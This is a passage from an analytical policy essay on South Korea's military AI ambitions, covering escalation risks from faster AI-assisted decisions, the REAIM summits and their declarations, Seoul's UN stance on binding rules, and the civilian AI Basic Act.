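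The strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day supports his warning about bad information. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a base, was now a school. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that human error was the likely cause. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late November, so AI's role in the strike remains unclear.

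The war also exposed a difficulty with relying on private AI companies. CSIS recounts that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's technology chief admitted that other models could not easily replace Claude. South Korea would face the same problem if it built its command system around one supplier.

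### The paradox of speed

Yang does see a danger in speed. As AI makes more of the decisions, people have less time to intervene, and each side's machines start reacting to the other's. Human hesitation used to slow crises down, and he fears it is disappearing. He calls this the "paradox of speed" because the speed that gives an army its advantage can also lead it into a war nobody chose.

Yang's example, for which he gives no source, is the Strait of Hormuz, where he says AI-based detection and automated responses repeatedly raised fears that local clashes would spread. In the accounts by CSIS and Klare, people still order the strikes. The better-documented danger is that officers approve targets faster than they can check them. Critics raised this at a Washington hearing in September, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics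 warn*. It can happen when only one side has AI, whereas the loop Yang describes needs automation on both sides.

Suon Choi, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, had set out the risks for Korea more carefully two months earlier in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026). The paper describes three ways AI could make a crisis worse. Imperfect systems could misread what the other side is doing. Faster decisions could leave less time to communicate before fighting starts. And because networked forces depend on a few hubs, Seoul or Washington could mistake a limited attack on one hub for an attempt to cripple the whole command system, and hit back too hard.

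Choi's most serious concern is that North Korea might use nuclear weapons early if it came to believe that South Korea could use AI to destroy its arsenal. South Korea wants AI to help it find North Korean missiles before launch, intercept those in flight and retaliate. More accurate AI would reduce the risk of misreading the enemy but could make early nuclear use more likely, because North Korea has more reason to fire first if South Korea is better at finding its missiles. Choi offers no evidence of what North Korea's leaders believe about South Korean AI, so the argument rests on the logic of deterrence.

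Yang and Choi both think AI can strengthen deterrence, and both worry about shrinking decision time. Yang also warns that an enemy can jam sensors or feed them false data. The two differ over what to do. Yang sees slow decisions mainly as a weakness that North Korea will exploit, and although he wants to manage the speed of AI, he does not say which decisions should stay slow. Choi proposes safeguards agreed with the United States, crisis communication with Pyongyang as far as possible, and systems designed to calm a crisis, such as AI border monitoring that could reduce false alarms. Choi's advice is more useful in a crisis that neither side wants, but it would do little against a deliberate attack of the kind Yang describes.

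### How far the lessons apply to Korea

The inter-Korean border runs mostly through mountains, while Ukraine's battlefields are largely open farmland. Ridges can block the radio link between an FPV drone and its pilot, although relay drones and fibre-optic cables partly solve this. Mountains also confine vehicles to a few valley roads, where drones would find them easily. Yang says doctrine must suit Korean conditions but does not analyse these differences.

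The case for cheap air defence applies better to South Korea. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, so a Shahed-type drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would arrive in roughly 17 minutes. South Korea would face rockets and artillery at the same time, which makes it even more wasteful to use Patriot missiles on drones.

The American targeting campaign would be much harder to repeat against North Korea. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and Israel had spent decades building up its spying on Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Israel recruited insiders and broke into street cameras and payment platforms. North Korea is far more closed and has fewer networks to break into, so an AI system would have less data to work with.

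Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after the first day's strikes. North Korea's leaders could see a thousand strikes in a day as an attempt to destroy their nuclear arsenal, which is the situation Choi fears. Yang's brief leaves nuclear weapons out of its attack scenario, although in his April op-ed he warns that North Korea is combining them with drones, rockets and attacks on the power grid.

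### What Seoul has done

The government had begun to address some of Yang's complaints before he made them. Choi reports that in January 2026 the defence ministry created a deputy minister's post and a bureau for AI, and that the government announced five secure sites where companies can work with defence data. The budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving rose fourfold to 142.7 billion won. The government also planned a separate law on defence AI. None of these measures shortens the years of testing that Yang blames for the slow pace.

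Choi also lists 500,000 "war drones" among the ministry's goals. This is probably a mistranslation of the "drone warriors" plan, which would train soldiers, and it makes South Korea's ambitions look much larger than they are.

The previous government promised in May 2024 to more than double the number of drones by 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Double the Number of Drones by 2026*. In April 2026 the forces fielded the RQ-105K, a medium-altitude reconnaissance drone and the sort of platform Yang thinks the forces already favour too much. In May a government task force was working on a national drone strategy, which Yang welcomed as a good sign. By mid-June the government had announced a strategy to create 2 trillion won of demand for drones over five years.

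That comes to 400 billion won a year. At 1,450 won to the dollar and Yang's price of $1,000 per FPV drone, the whole sum would buy only about 275,000 drones a year, around 7% of what Ukraine acquired in 2025. Yang objects instead that the government has not made clear where and how it would use the drones.

Command and control is on a slower schedule. South Korea hopes to take over wartime command of its forces from the United States in 2028, but its upgraded command system, which is meant to use AI to analyse the battlefield and support decisions, is not due to be operational until 2029.

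## The case for Korean leadership on rules for AI

Yang wants South Korea to decide faster, although he also fears the effects of speed in a crisis. Three years earlier, in his opinion piece of February 2023, Shim argued that the country should lead the writing of international rules for military AI. The first REAIM summit was taking place at the time. South Korea has since brought governments together to discuss such rules, but it has not persuaded the main military powers to agree on them.

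### Shim's argument

Shim starts with a hypothetical accident in which an AI system automatically launches an attack and, because of biased data or a faulty algorithm, mistakes civilians for combatants. He asks who should answer for the deaths and at what stage people need to be in control to prevent them, but leaves both questions open. Under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the harder problem is individual guilt. Engineers, procurement officials and the commander may all have contributed. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and an officer who trusted a wrong recommendation may have had neither.

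Governments began discussing such weapons at the UN in 2014, and in 2016 they set up a formal group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Shim says the talks then stalled because some states wanted broad international regulation, while the United States, Britain and other advanced countries feared that it would hold back research. This account is fair but incomplete, because the group works by consensus, which lets a single government block a stronger text, and Russia has also resisted a binding treaty.

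Shim concludes that middle powers leaning to neither side have to take the lead. He thinks South Korea is well placed to do so because it supports a rules-based order, has a strong AI industry and understands the technology. Park had made a related point about technical standards, as she worried that South Korea would be absent when others wrote them. Shim is more ambitious and wants the country to bring opposing camps together. Middle powers have led arms control before, as Canada did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and neither did South Korea, which relies on mines along its border.

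Shim also has a practical reason. In 2018 more than 50 foreign AI researchers boycotted joint research with KAIST, South Korea's best-known science and technology university, over its work on AI for defence. KAIST had just opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and Shim says the researchers wrongly believed that the university was developing killer robots. They called off the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Shim concludes from this that South Korea should help set international rules, so that it can develop AI without alarming other countries. However, a specific promise by one university was enough to end the boycott, without any new international rule.

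### Three summits

REAIM widened the discussion from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a document that governments could endorse, but none is legally binding.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
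| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

About 2,000 officials and experts came to the Seoul summit, which South Korea hosted with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. Thirty countries sent a government representative but did not endorse the blueprint, according to johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI*, a repost of an article by Zena Assaad. China was one of them, but its presence had some value because REAIM is one of the few places where American and Chinese officials discuss military AI, as Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) points out.

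The blueprint, REAIM (2024), has 20 points. Its supporters agreed that people remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. This partly answers Shim's question, because someone must be responsible for the civilian deaths, but it doesn't settle who. They also agreed to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Point 12 says that work on responsible AI should not hamper research, development or experimentation. On the dispute that Shim blamed for the UN deadlock, the blueprint therefore favors the states that feared limits, which probably made it easier for the United States to sign.

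The main criticism of the blueprint is that nobody has committed money or staff to it. Manoj Harjani of RSIS makes this argument in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) and adds that the blueprint gives no guidance on implementation. For instance, it encourages legal reviews of new weapons, but only a few countries can carry them out, and AI is harder to review than a missile because the same software can do many jobs. Harjani suggests that each of the five host countries lead a working group, and that states that endorsed the blueprint help pay for the expert commission the Netherlands set up after the first summit.

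The best reply is that norms can matter before anyone funds them, especially when a binding treaty is unlikely. Harjani accepts much of this, and points out that the Netherlands and South Korea took key ideas from REAIM to the UN General Assembly, where a committee passed their resolution in November 2024. The resolution asked the secretary-general to report on military AI, which gave governments outside REAIM a reason to state their views. The General Assembly adopted another resolution on the subject a year later. This is a real achievement for two middle powers, and the discussion no longer depends on somebody offering to host the next summit, but it provides no money for legal reviews.

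### What happened in A Coruña

South Korea had expected the third summit in September 2025, but Spain held it in early February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the final document on 5 February (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). They included South Korea, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. More governments joined afterwards, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. About two-thirds are European. The list includes Japan, Singapore, Pakistan and the Philippines, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

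The new document, REAIM (2026), contains much of the guidance that Harjani had missed. Its recommendations to governments include:

- testing each AI system for defined uses, and making such tests part of procurement;
- keeping audit trails and reporting incidents;
- setting out clear chains of command, and considering digital forensics and other ways to investigate what went wrong;
- appointing an official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work;
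- considering arrangements for communication in a crisis.

These steps are directly relevant to Shim's accident. If an army records what data a system used, what it recommended and who approved the attack, investigators have a chance of finding out who was at fault. But the document uses many soft verbs, such as "consider" and "encourage", and sets no budget or deadlines.

The more concrete text has fewer supporters than the vaguer one. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several people at the summit said that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The two explanations are hard to separate. If Afina is right, however, a broker has to choose between useful detail and more signatures.

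Shim has become gloomier about middle powers. In his chapter of the Asan Institute's *Asan International Security Outlook 2026* (2025), he wrote that their role in 2025 had been limited and they came together or drifted apart according to their own interests. He described an "absence of a mediator" in world politics and put his hopes in smaller coalitions of willing states. His main example is the agreement between Ukraine and the Council of Europe to set up a special tribunal to try Russian leaders for the crime of aggression. The chapter does not discuss AI, but it fits the A Coruña result two months later better than his 2023 column does. At A Coruña, a group of mostly like-minded states agreed on some sensible practices, and the largest military powers stayed out.

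### South Korea's position at the UN

Shim's case also depends on South Korea being impartial between states that want broad regulation and states that fear it. Its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI suggests that it is closer to the second group. South Korea wrote that it would be "premature" to establish legally binding rules before states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is. It also warned that governance focused too much on risk or restriction may stifle innovation, and it wanted discussions to proceed step by step.

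The submission repeats several of the Seoul blueprint's principles almost word for word, including the one on human responsibility. It also sets out South Korea's view that military AI could help soldiers tell civilians from combatants, help nuclear inspectors find anomalies in their data, and monitor ceasefires. South Korea was already testing a "smart camp" with its peacekeepers in South Sudan. These examples are reasonable but mostly cover the least controversial uses.

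The submission deliberately leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, so it does not show South Korea's position on a treaty covering them. On other military AI, it places Seoul fairly clearly among the governments that are cautious about binding rules. South Korea might still be able to broker an agreement, since a government that shares Washington's worries about research may find it easier to keep American officials in the talks. But states that want binding rules have little reason to see it as neutral, and the United States did not sign in 2026 despite the two governments' similar views.

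Diplomatic interest has at least continued through a change of government. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit under President Yoon Suk-yeol, and his successor, Lee Jae Myung, was due to chair a high-level Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The debate was the signature event of South Korea's month as Council president, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

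### Writing limits while building weapons

There is good reason to doubt that a country adopting military AI so quickly can write credible limits on it. Choi reports that Hanwha, whose subsidiary was KAIST's partner in 2018, is developing a weapon that would use AI in flight to detect targets and launch attack drones at them. The company is aiming for 2029. Korea Aerospace Industries is working on an AI pilot for fighter jets. Projects like these give the Korean government an obvious interest in rules that permit them, and its UN submission is consistent with that interest.

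South Korea plans to appoint a chief AI officer for defence. The title resembles that of the chief responsible AI officer recommended at A Coruña, but the jobs differ. The Korean government wants the officer because responsibility for AI was scattered across the ministry, the procurement agency and the services, and progress was slow. It did mention accountability, along with budgets and data. Still, an official judged by how fast the forces adopt AI may not be the best person to hold a system back.

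One argument for Korean leadership is that only countries that build military AI can write rules that work. South Korea already uses AI to analyse surveillance footage near the border, so its officers should know something about false alarms and how much people trust the machine. A promise of restraint also means more from a country that has military AI, because it gives something up by making the promise. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the major nuclear arms treaties while they were building nuclear weapons, and few people thought this disqualified them.

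Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, similarly said at A Coruña that rapid Russian and Chinese progress made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, although he also called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". A report on buying military AI by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, includes a section on reconciling faster procurement with commitments to responsible use (SIPRI, 2026).

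The second answer is more convincing for testing, record-keeping and training. An army that buys AI quickly needs these for its own safety, so South Korea would lose little by adopting them first and publishing how it did so. The answer is less convincing for outright bans or limits on speed, because South Korea would give up an advantage over North Korea, which nobody expects to accept the same limits. Choi hopes that international standards would put indirect pressure on Pyongyang and wants Seoul to raise AI safety in future inter-Korean talks. That seems optimistic, given that years of binding UN sanctions have not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme.

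### Civilian rules

South Korea has gone further with civilian AI, which Shim's column does not cover. On 21 May 2024 Yoon opened the AI Seoul Summit, an AI safety meeting that South Korea held with Britain, partly by video. The participating governments issued the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and 16 companies, including Samsung and Naver, made voluntary safety commitments. Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea also planned to open its own AI safety institute that year.

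The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). It took effect on 22 January 2026, as Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, notes. The law combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies:

- They must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label generated content.
- They must manage the risks of systems whose training used more than a set amount of computing power.
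- They must check whether a system is "high-impact", meaning that it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. If it is, they must document how they manage its risks and be able to explain its results.
- Foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds must appoint an agent in South Korea.

Fines are low, at no more than 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation, argues that these duties burden companies without making them accountable. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) praises the law's national strategy but objects that companies must produce assessments and reports whether or not their systems work safely. ITIF also thinks the definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover statistical models in spreadsheets, and that computing power is a poor guide to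 risk. It proposes that each ministry set measurable targets for AI in its field, that a state standards institute design the tests, and that the AI safety institute check systems already in use.

The objection has some force, since a company can complete an impact assessment and still sell a harmful product. But the paperwork is useful after an accident, when a regulator needs to know what the company had checked, much as military investigators would need audit trails. ITIF's alternative also depends on tests that do not yet exist for many uses, and on a safety institute that had only 14 staff in 2025, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*. Korean campaigners have the opposite worry, that the country will miss its chance to set up proper oversight in the rush to develop AI, according to an article published by APC, a network of digital rights groups. Six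 months after the law took effect, Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) still found challenges in implementing it.

The Act does not apply to the accident Shim described, because Article 4 excludes AI for national defence and security. CSIS adds that no other law gives a clear basis for using AI in those fields. The government's planned defence AI law, which legislators were due to propose in early 2026 and pass by the middle of the year, could fill the gap. But Choi describes it mainly as a way to organise the adoption of AI across the armed forces, and she mentions no limits on how they may use it.
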